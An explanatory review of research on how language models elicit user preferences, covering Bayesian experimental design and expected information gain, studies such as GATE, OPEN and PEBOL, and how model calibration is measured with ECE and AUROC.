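# Why language models struggle to learn what people want: uncertainty, mental states and informative questions

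## How a system learns what a person wants by asking

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) says in its abstract that earlier work had shown language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to struggle with quantifying uncertainty, modelling human mental states and asking informative questions, all of which are part of learning what people want. It doesn't name that earlier work there. The paper's own experiment, in which people chose between news articles, measured how good the questions and predictions were but did not test the three abilities separately.

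Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Market researchers have done it for decades, with surveys that make people trade a lower price against a better product. It matters more now that people let software act for them. A request to book a flight to Denver on Friday is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to fulfil it as the person wishes. For example, it doesn't say how much a direct flight is worth to them or whether there is an airline they refuse to fly. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question to get the missing information. A bad guess in a chat takes another message to correct, but if the assistant books the wrong flight on the person's credit card, they lose the fare.

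People seldom volunteer everything a system needs to know about their preferences. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired up online workers for a flight-booking game and collected 2,568 instructions. One player had secret preferences, and the other had to book the flight. Some instructions, like "i like the flight that is $64", were enough to make one booking but gave almost no information that would help with the next. Other players tried to describe everything they cared about, but it was still unclear how much of one thing they would give up for another.

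*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized this situation as a game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and the robot starts with a probability for each possibility. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that an assistant in such a game has a reason to interact with the person, because doing so reduces its uncertainty. They built a version in the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses as goals. Their assistant worked alongside a simulated user, a program that imitates human builders. With the assistant's help, the simulated user placed or removed about 158 blocks per house instead of 200, and the share of the house that was finished rose from 71% to 80%. The assistant learned by watching rather than by asking questions in words. When a human player broke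 one of the extra blocks in a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the others. The same mathematics applies to answered questions, since an answer is also evidence about what a person wants.

### The Bayesian standard

Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a theory of how to ask good questions, called Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) review it in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*. In this theory, an experiment can be a clinical trial or a question to a customer.

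The theory begins with a list of what the person might want. Write θ (theta) for the person's actual preferences and P(θ) for the probability that the system gives to each candidate before the next question. These probabilities are the prior. The second ingredient is the likelihood, P(answer | q, θ), the probability that a person with preferences θ would give a particular answer to question q. Once the answer arrives, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

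P(θ | answer, q) = P(answer | q, θ) × P(θ) / P(answer | q)

Each candidate gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the answer, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one again. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next round. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses an assistant that updates this way as the standard for judging language models in its flight-recommendation experiments. In each round, the assistant is shown which flight the user likes best. It carries its updated probabilities forward, assuming that the user's tastes stay the same throughout.

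A single number, the entropy, expresses how much is still unknown:

H[θ] = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

The sum runs over all the candidates and is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) use the example of lost car keys in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*. The entropy is zero for somebody who knows where the keys are, and high for somebody who thinks every spot in the apartment is equally likely.

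An answer is informative to the extent that it lowers the entropy. Nobody knows the answer before asking, though, so the system has to go through the possible answers, work out the posterior that each would produce, and average the entropies that remain, with more weight on the more probable answers. The average fall in entropy is the question's expected information gain, or EIG:

EIG(q) = H[θ] − E[H[θ | answer, q]]

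where E stands for the average over answers. The system does this for every question it is considering and asks the one with the highest EIG. *GUIDE* (2026), a recent preference-elicitation system, holds such a contest on every turn and has a language model write out only the winning question. Picking questions one at a time has a known drawback: a dull opening question may be what makes a sharp second question possible. GUIDE therefore has an optional setting that looks ahead to the follow-up.

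The same quantity can take another form, which is often easier to think with:

EIG(q) = H[answer] − E[H[answer | θ]]

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the system. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be to somebody who knew the person's preferences exactly. A question is therefore informative only if its answer is hard to predict because the person's preferences are unknown. A question the person would answer more or less at random doesn't meet this condition.

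When the question is a choice between two options, the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. Handa and colleagues write it for options made up of features, such as whether an article discusses science. The list φ(a) records the features of option a, θ holds the weight that the person gives to each feature, and multiplying the two and adding up gives the option's appeal, θ·φ(a). The probability of choosing a over b is then

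P(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two options appeal equally, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in appeal raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. The formula therefore allows for people sometimes picking the option they like less, most often when the options are close in appeal. If every candidate reader finds two articles equally appealing, the system cannot predict which one a person will choose and learns nothing from the choice, so the EIG is zero.

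### Four kinds of reader

Suppose a news service knows that its readers come in four equally common kinds: those who want short science articles, long science articles, short politics articles or long politics articles. When a new reader signs up, each kind has probability 1/4, so the entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that can sort users into types similarly and compute the gain for every criterion it has not yet asked about.

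"Science or politics?" splits the four kinds into two pairs. Either answer leaves two equally likely kinds, reducing the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. "Do you want short science articles?" separates one kind from the other three. A yes has probability 1/4 and identifies the kind, a gain of 2 bits. A no leaves three kinds, or 1.585 bits of entropy, a gain of only 0.415 bits. The average gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits. "Do you like articles to be well written?" yields 0 bits because everybody gives the same answer.

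A question with two possible answers can yield at most 1 bit of information. A question with many possible answers can yield far more, as *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) notes for a guessing game. For example, "What do you like to read?" could in principle yield both bits at once.

All of this assumes that people answer correctly. They misread questions, click the wrong button or speak loosely. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had people answer yes/no questions about a game board that they could see in full, and they were right 92.5% of the time. Let the news service's readers be slightly worse and give the wrong answer 10% of the time. For a two-way question that a share p of readers would truthfully answer with yes, the gain becomes

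EIG = H_b(0.1 + 0.8p) − H_b(0.1)

where H_b(p) is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p. The term at the end, 0.47 bits, is uncertainty that the errors themselves put in. The even split now yields 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

If the new reader answers "science", the probability of each science kind rises to 45% and that of each politics kind drops to 5%, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.47. Asking "short or long?" next would reduce it by another 0.53 bits on average. Repeating "science or politics?" would reduce it by only 0.21, assuming a second slip would be independent of the first. The best question depends on what the person has already said, so a system that doesn't update on the last answer will also misjudge which question to ask next.

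With the same reader, the system could also start from a bad estimate, assigning a probability of 97% to short science articles and 1% to each of the other kinds for no good reason. Under these probabilities, only 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain, so no question can be expected to remove more than that.

| Question | Equal probabilities, no wrong answers | Equal probabilities, 10% wrong | 97% on short science, 10% wrong |
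|---|---|---|---|
| Science or politics? (two against two) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Short science articles? (one against three) | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Well-written articles? (all alike) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected information gain in bits.

No question looks worth the reader's time. Given those probabilities, it is reasonable to stop asking and send short science articles, which will be wrong for three out of four new readers.

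Suppose the system asks anyway, and the reader, who wants long politics articles, truthfully answers "politics" and then "long". These answers would raise the probability of long politics articles to 81% if the system had started with equal probabilities, but from the overconfident start they raise it to only 41% and leave short science articles at 49%. The first answer also raises the entropy from 0.24 bits to 0.85. The expected gain from a question is never negative, but a surprising answer can leave the system less sure, which is an improvement here because the system was confident in the wrong kind of article.

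### How the three abilities depend on one another

In this scheme, the prior and the posterior represent the system's uncertainty. The 97% in the example was poorly calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence did not match the share of cases in which it was right.

To calculate the likelihood, which is how probable each answer is from somebody with given tastes, a system needs a user model, a picture of what one person wants, knows, believes and intends. Building one takes theory of mind, the ability to work out such things about somebody else. Suppose half of the service's science readers claim to prefer politics because it sounds more serious, and everybody else answers truthfully. A system whose user model includes this will put the chance that a reader who says "politics" really wants science at one in three. A system whose model assumes 10% random slips will put it at one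 in ten. The first system will also rate the question as less informative, at 0.31 bits, and may look for a wording that gives readers less reason to try to sound serious. A system that treats every answer as certain does even worse. A single slip of the finger makes it assign zero probability to the reader's true preference, and because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, no later answer can raise it again.

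A good user model can also infer more from the same words. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. The user named the airline and didn't mention the price, which suggests that they chose the flight for its airline, though the choice alone would suggest that they may well like expensive flights. Their likelihood is therefore a mixture of two reasons for choosing words: to get the right flight booked now, and to describe one's tastes for later. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the user's language only as a description of which flight to book.

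Asking well also needs someone to think of candidate questions. Ranking them by expected information requires only the prior and the likelihood. Ranking them by the value of information, which is how much asking a question first is expected to improve the final decision, also depends on what the system can do with the answer. A service that publishes only short articles would gain the 0.53 bits from asking about length but have no use for them.

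This makes bad questioning hard to diagnose from a transcript. A model that asks nothing may be overconfident, or it may predict that the answers will be unreliable. A model that asks the same thing twice may have failed to update on the first reply, or it may not have generated a better question. Counting poor questions shows that something went wrong, but to find out where, an experimenter has to measure the model's probabilities and its picture of the person separately.

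### An ideal that people miss too

People don't do these calculations in conversation, and it shows in the questions they ask. Rothe and colleagues had participants ask whatever they liked about three ships hidden on a six-by-six grid, as in the game Battleship. There are 1.6 million possible arrangements, few enough for a computer to score every question exactly. Participants asked inventive, useful questions, but rarely the best one. Yet when participants judged questions that other people had written, they strongly preferred the best. The difficulty seems to lie more in thinking of a good question than in recognising one. People come closer to the best question on simpler tasks. Rothe and colleagues cite work by Ruggeri and colleagues in which adults, limited to yes/no questions about categories, asked a first question that was very nearly optimal.

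*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* offers an explanation that is still Bayesian but requires less effort. It hypothesizes that a person thinks of a handful of questions, compares them by expected information gain and asks the one that scores highest. Such a person misses the best question if they don't think of it.

A language model can therefore fall short of the ideal without being worse than a person. Grand and colleagues compared models with both in a yes/no version of the ship game, again allowing for 10% wrong answers, so that no question could yield more than 0.53 bits. Human players averaged 0.35 bits a question, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.47, and its older GPT-4o averaged 0.30. The comparison is rough, because each player asked about boards that their own earlier moves had produced, but the order of the three is clear enough. Unlike a ship's position, though, what a person wants may not be settled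 before anyone asks.

Questions about preferences are harder to score than questions in Battleship, where the rules fix the list of possible boards. No rules fix the list of possible tastes in films. *BED-LLM* (2025), which applied the method to film recommendations, identifies two difficulties, which are defining a closed set of candidates for θ and getting the language model to form suitable estimates of its own uncertainty. Its solution was to make each candidate a paragraph describing a viewer's tastes. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method works only as well as the underlying model matches reality, and that rules of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model. For preferences, then, the "best" question is best relative to a list of candidates and a likelihood that a researcher wrote down. A language model that asks a different question may have made a mistake,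 or it may be drawing on something about people that the researcher's list left out.

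## What the first elicitation studies measured

Five months before Handa and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2024, four of its seven authors released a preprint with a more encouraging result. It was later published as *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). In this study GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, questioned people about their preferences and then predicted their decisions. The approach is called GATE, for generative active task elicitation.

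### GPT-4 as an interviewer

Li and colleagues had each participant discuss what they liked to read online, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what they thought a valid email address looks like. For email addresses, the researchers wanted each person's own belief, regardless of the official standard. After up to five minutes, participants judged a set of test cases: 16 newspaper and magazine articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 strings of text that might be email addresses. GPT-4 read what each person had said and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case.

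GPT-4 either made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes/no questions, or asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoyed and why. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the reading task, two more groups rated real news articles, which the researchers drew either at random or from 15 clusters to cover a range of topics. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of task and method.

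The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a yes at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The researchers tracked how far this score rose above its level before any interaction and took the area under the curve, so learning something in the first minute counted for more than learning it in the fifth.

All three formats improved the predictions on all three subjects, but for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the made-up examples. Open-ended questions beat every alternative in the reading task. They also beat the written paragraphs on email addresses and roughly matched them on stealing bread. People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

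Part of the email result comes from the paragraphs, which made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted "user@domain.edu". People also overestimated how much they had covered. In the reading task, those who wrote paragraphs rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards.

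Li and colleagues preregistered these experiments and ran them on real people, so the results are good evidence that a 2023 model could learn useful things about somebody by asking. It is harder to judge how good the questions were, because the experiments compared GPT-4 with people's unaided descriptions and with articles that nobody had picked for that reader. No condition included a system that calculates expected information gain. GPT-4's advantage over the other methods was also less often significant by the end of the five minutes, which suggests that its questions brought out useful information early and little afterwards.

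In early trials with free conversation, the model sometimes repeated itself or followed the person's latest remark and drifted from the task, so the researchers restricted it to fixed formats. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 overall as the interviewer, but it tended to stay on one topic for too long. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral kept asking about it for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral responded with a question about whether they had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

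A rerun with the newer GPT-4o as predictor gave similar results for the reading and bread tasks but weaker ones for email addresses. One person answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, and GPT-4o predicted from this that they would reject "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues call the answer noisy. But the person may only have meant that the period was optional, in which case they were consistent and GPT-4o misinterpreted the answer.

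### How OPEN chooses a question

Li and colleagues suggested that later work could measure uncertainty explicitly. Handa and colleagues built a system called OPEN that does this by dividing the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian model.

GPT-4 first lists ten topics that might affect what people choose to read, such as politics, health or cooking, and ranks them by importance. These topics are the features in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the system represents a reader as ten weights. Before the first question, each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero, which favours neither liking nor disliking the topic. The distribution is wider for topics GPT-4 ranked higher, on the assumption that people differ more about the things that matter most to them.

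The exact posterior for this model can't be computed in practice, so OPEN approximates it with a particle filter, a set of hypothetical readers who each have their own ten weights. The more similar these readers are, the less uncertain the estimate of the real reader's weights.

Each question offers a choice between two articles that cover two topics each. Ten topics allow 45 such articles and 990 pairs of them. OPEN calculates the expected information gain of the pairs and picks the pair with the highest. GPT-4 then turns that pair into a readable question and makes up a title and a one-sentence description for each article.

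Suppose a reader is offered science with cooking or politics with sport, and picks science with cooking. OPEN then gives an imaginary reader who had a 90% chance of making that choice nine times as much weight as one with exactly the opposite tastes, who had a 10% chance. It fits a normal distribution to the reweighted imaginary readers, draws a new set from it and looks for the next question.

Predicting a choice between real articles requires information about their content, so GPT-4 scores each one on the ten topics. OPEN then picks the article that the crowd, on average, would be more likely to choose.

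### What each comparison isolates

About 40 people took part in each version of the study. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles, based on the headline and opening lines. The articles ranged from the week's cooking to the fighting in Myanmar. Handa and colleagues measured how accurately the system predicted the 15 choices after each answer, subtracted its accuracy before the first answer, and added up these gains over time.

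| Source of the questions | Format | Predictor | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Pairs, worded by GPT-4 | OPEN | 44 |
| OPEN | Pairs, as raw feature lists | OPEN | 39 |
| GPT-4 | Pairs | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN | Pairs, worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | Pairs | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | Open-ended | GPT-4 | 39 |

Conditions in the study by Handa and colleagues.

When OPEN chose the questions, its own predictions improved more than GPT-4's did. Both predictors had the same kind of evidence, so the gap comes from how they used it. Handa and colleagues conclude that language models were still worse at learning preferences from a person's answers.

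Some of the gap may come from the set-up, though. The researchers told GPT-4 to give only a guess and a probability, so it had to weigh up the whole conversation without working anything out in writing. The score also measures how much each predictor improves on its own starting point. If GPT-4 already had a fair idea of what most people would pick, it had less room to improve than OPEN, whose starting weights favour no topic.

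When OPEN made the predictions, its own pairwise questions also produced better results than GPT-4's. This comparison isolates the choice of question, but Handa and colleagues had told GPT-4 to "go for breadth rather than depth" and to cover different aspects each time. Working out how much more somebody likes science than cooking takes repeated comparisons, which these instructions discourage. One participant complained that the pairwise questions "should have been comparing my previous choices together as well". GPT-4 may have been bad at making such comparisons, or it may have been following its instructions. OPEN also had an advantage because it chose questions with the same formula that it later used to make predictions.

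GPT-4's wording of OPEN's questions was essential. Participants who read the questions as raw lists of features specified their preferences much less accurately, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than pairwise ones, including those OPEN had chosen, so GPT-4 could evidently use some of the extra information in a free answer. OPEN with its own predictor still did better, but that predictor couldn't read free text, so nobody could test it on answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 may therefore have asked good open-ended questions but used the answers poorly.

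The people who answered those questions were less impressed. One said that the chatbot missed much of what they told it, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said that it "continued to ask the same exact question in the same way". Handa and colleagues report that the transcripts support both complaints.

People couldn't easily have supplied the missing information themselves. Participants also ranked the ten topics by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. People may know that they prefer science to cooking but be unable to say by how much.

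### What the study says about the three weaknesses

The results suggest that GPT-4 made poorer use of people's answers than a simple Bayesian model did, and that its pairwise questions were less useful to that Bayesian model. These results come from one language model from 2023 and one set of 15 article pairs. The paper shows the main scores in a bar chart with error bars of one standard error and reports no significance tests.

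The study doesn't measure calibration. GPT-4 had to state the probability that each guess was right, so the study could easily have compared those probabilities with the model's actual success rate, but the published scores count only whether the guesses were right. The paper cites work by Tian and colleagues on getting models to state their confidence, but as a template for its prompts.

In pilot runs by Li and colleagues, the model sometimes gave the same yes or no answer for every test case. They thought this might be a calibration problem, with the model's threshold for saying yes set wrong, so they switched to probabilities. When they rescored the main experiment by how well those probabilities separated the yeses from the noes, the gains were smaller and much noisier. They again suspected poor calibration but didn't test for it.

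There is even less evidence on mental states. No condition in the OPEN study asked GPT-4 what a participant knew or believed, or why they had answered as they did, and the paper cites no research on theory of mind. The complaints about an "agenda" don't settle whether the chatbot understood participants, since a chatbot can understand someone fairly well and not use that understanding when writing the next question.

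### Tests with simulated users

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) provides the clearest evidence, among the works Handa and colleagues cite, for the remaining weakness, that models ask uninformative questions. It uses 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of the same type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. GPT-4 also played the shopper, who wanted one of the ten and would answer only yes/no questions. If all ten products are equally likely, there are 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so three such questions can't always identify the right one.

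Their algorithm had GPT-4 write eight questions and judge which answers would fit which products. It then asked the question with the highest expected information gain. After three questions, it was better at finding the right product than GPT-4 alone was after four. GPT-4 still did worse than the algorithm when it was made to think in writing about what to ask.

All the methods used the same procedure to pick the product at the end, so only the questions differed. GPT-4 wrote all the questions, and its judgements about the products supplied everything the calculation needed. But it could not reliably put its best question first. This is a more specific fault than being unable to think of good questions, and it is easy to fix if a program can do the calculation.

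Finding the one item out of ten that a shopper wants is more like a guessing game than like learning a person's tastes, and the difference affects the results. In *BED-LLM*, plain prompting came closer to the Bayesian method on film preferences than in Twenty Questions, although the Bayesian method still led to better recommendations. Simulated shoppers are another limitation. When Li and colleagues substituted GPT-4 for their participants, it broadly reproduced the human results for reading and email addresses but not for the ethics of stealing bread.

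*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a harder task. The model received descriptions of 100 restaurants, films or recipes and could ask ten yes/no questions to find the one that a simulated user liked. The paper compared it with PEBOL, a method that kept a probability distribution for how much the user would like each item. PEBOL picked an item that looked promising or whose appeal was uncertain, and GPT-3.5 then asked about some aspect of it. A much smaller language model estimated how well each item fitted the answer.

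Each list of ten recommendations scored 1 if the favourite came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. In the first version of the paper, PEBOL's average score after ten questions was 131% higher than GPT-3.5's for restaurants, 88% higher for films and 55% higher for recipes. With recipes, GPT-3.5 kept up for four turns, but its score then dropped sharply and took another five turns to recover.

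These gaps are large, but GPT-3.5 on its own had to read 100 descriptions, choose the questions, remember the answers and rank the items. PEBOL took over most of that work, so the experiment can't show which task caused the gaps. Repeated questions were probably part of the problem, since reminding GPT-3.5 which aspects it had already asked about raised even PEBOL's score by about half on average.

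Newer work has used these systems as baselines or borrowed parts of them. *GUIDE* reports better recommendations than OPEN and PEBOL in the first few turns, in tests where simulated investors chose portfolios. Its language-model steps run on the far more recent Claude Opus 4.7. *GUIDE* also takes its starting features from survey data, whereas OPEN has a language model make up the list. A model may choose features that don't predict real decisions, a possibility that the 2024 study didn't test.

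*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) borrowed OPEN's way of setting the prior and tested it on flat-hunting in Madrid. A language model interviewed a simulated tenant, then either gave a number for how much each feature, such as rent or floor area, mattered or only ranked the features, as in OPEN. The system then asked the tenant 25 times to choose between flats.

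When the system started from the model's numbers, it ended up ordering 48.8% of test pairs correctly, about what a coin toss would achieve. When it started from the ranking, it reached 61.3%. Eichelbeck and colleagues interpret the failure as a sign of overconfidence, because the numbers were wrong, came with no indication of how unsure the model was, and misled the system so much that 25 real answers didn't correct it. However, a fixed set of weights that the researchers wrote by hand reached 60.5%, which is within the margin of error of the ranking's result. They suggest that this is because nearly all their simulated tenants wanted low rent, so the interview added little to a sensible guess.

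## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Eichelbeck and colleagues blamed overconfidence when a language model's numbers misled their flat-hunting system, and Li and colleagues suspected poor calibration when their rescored results were noisy. Both explanations were interpretations, since measuring calibration requires a large set of predictions, each with a probability and an outcome to compare it with.

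### Scoring calibration

A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

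ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 predictions about which flight a user will want. It makes 60 of them with 90% confidence, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It makes the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The assistant's average confidence was 78% and its accuracy was 66%, so its overconfidence, the difference between the two, is 0.12, the same as its ECE. The two measures differ when a model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. If 36 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, overall accuracy would have been 78% and overconfidence would have been zero, but the ECE would have doubled to 0.24.

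Neither number measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong separates them perfectly, though its confidence is far too high if it is often wrong. A model that reports 66% every time and is right 66% of the time has an ECE of zero but can't separate them at all. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flight assistant scores only 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

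In practice, too, a confidence score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ten ways of estimating confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions. For ordinary instruction-following models, the probability of the whole answer ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41. A score computed from the models' internal activations was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05, but its AUROC of 0.57 was little better than chance. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), the largest of three models had a higher ECE than the other two but was the best at identifying which decisions to hand over to someone else.

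An assistant that has time for one question needs only a good ranking, since it just has to find what it is least sure of. To decide whether to ask at all, it needs an accurate probability. Suppose a wrong booking is ten times as bad for the user as an unnecessary question. The assistant should then book without asking only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. Following that rule, the assistant in the example would book 60 flights without asking and get 18 of them wrong. A developer with enough past outcomes can correct this by treating every "90%" as 70%, but this won't improve a poor ranking.

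### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read its confidence from these probabilities. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

If a model answers yes or no straight away, its token probabilities should match the agreement between repeated answers. When "yes" has a probability of 70%, about seven answers in ten will be yes. The two differ when the model reasons in writing first. In ten runs, the reasoning may lead to yes seven times and to no three times, but once the text contains "so the answer is yes", the next "yes" is almost certain. The token probability of the final answer is then close to 100% in every run, while the agreement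 is still 70%. If asked for its confidence, the model might give a different figure, such as 85%.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to score token probabilities against the correct answers in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but found that the models' written reasoning distorted those probabilities. They still published a comparison for GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. The models' stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

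Free wording also makes confidence harder to measure, because the probability of a single answer is split among phrasings such as "yes", "definitely" and "she would". Agreement between repeated answers can be misleading too, since a model that makes the same mistake every time gives answers that agree completely.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is easy, and for many products it is the only practical option. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that most commercial services hide token probabilities, and that repeated sampling at every step of a long task is slow and expensive. But models, like people, tend to give round numbers. The non-reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested chose a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers about life expectancy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence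 in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a reflection of internal uncertainty.

A calibration error means little without the method used to measure the model's confidence, because different methods can give very different errors for the same model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11 when they read its confidence from the probability of the word "true", 0.41 when they asked for a percentage, and 0.45 when it had to pick a phrase from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

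A model's confidence can still help predict whether it will decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a rise of 0.1 in GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence was associated with a fall of about 12 percentage points in its chance of declining.

### Facts, requests and preferences

When a user asks for a flight to Denver on Friday, the assistant may be unsure of a fact it can look up, such as whether the nine o'clock flight is direct. It may be unsure what the request means, such as whether "Friday" is tomorrow or next week. Only the user can settle that, but they almost certainly have one day in mind. Or it may be unsure of a preference, such as whether the user would pay $80 more to avoid a connection. The user may never have thought about that, and might decide differently on another day.

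A model can be well calibrated on facts but badly calibrated on preferences. Suppose an assistant makes 900 factual claims at 90% confidence, and 810 are right. It also predicts, at 90% confidence, that each of 100 users will pay for the direct flight, and 60 do. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero on the facts and 0.30 on the preferences. Over all 1,000 predictions it is only 0.03, because factual claims make up 90% of them. Someone who saw only the overall figure might wrongly trust the assistant to decide when to ask about preferences.

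An assistant can be well calibrated about preferences without knowing what any particular user wants. If 60% of all users would pay for the direct flight, an assistant that assigns every user a 60% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the users who would pay from those who wouldn't.

That 60% can also describe two different situations, which a single confidence number can't distinguish. Each user might pay for the direct flight on 60% of trips, more or less at random, in which case asking what they chose last time gains no information. Or 60% of users might always pay and 40% never do, in which case the same question gains 0.97 bits if they answer truthfully. Statisticians call the uncertainty aleatoric in the first situation, because no further information would remove it, and epistemic in the second. Kirchhof and colleagues, whom Matsnev cites, argue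 that the distinction breaks down in conversation, because the same uncertainty is irreducible at the moment of answering but reducible if the chatbot can ask a follow-up question.

Even studies of recommendation can measure confidence about facts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares stated confidence with the share of recommended items that exist in the shop's catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%. This is a serious failure of calibration, but an item's presence in the catalogue doesn't show that the customer would like it.

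Sometimes the information given doesn't determine what a person prefers. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models then make unstated assumptions, for instance by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering them an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not in others, which suggests that they sometimes fail to detect that information is missing. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for replies in which a model relies on an assumed preference without disclosing the assumption.

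### Confidence on factual questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

That nine-point gap depends heavily on which questions the test included. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have documented this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

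LifeEval is a test designed to vary only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, estimates their age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the actual figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they gave 80.5%, when it was 92.0%.

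The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were the best calibrated. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 53.4%, and its guesses had a 53.8% chance of being right. Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of 79.8%, but its guesses had only a 53.0% chance of being right. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so the reasoning models' advantage was almost entirely in estimating how likely their guesses were to be right.

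LifeEval is encouraging for preference elicitation because both involve predictions about individuals that nobody could make with certainty from the information given. However, the models may have seen the life tables in training, and no similar tables exist for preferences such as how many 40-year-old women would pay $80 to avoid a connecting flight.

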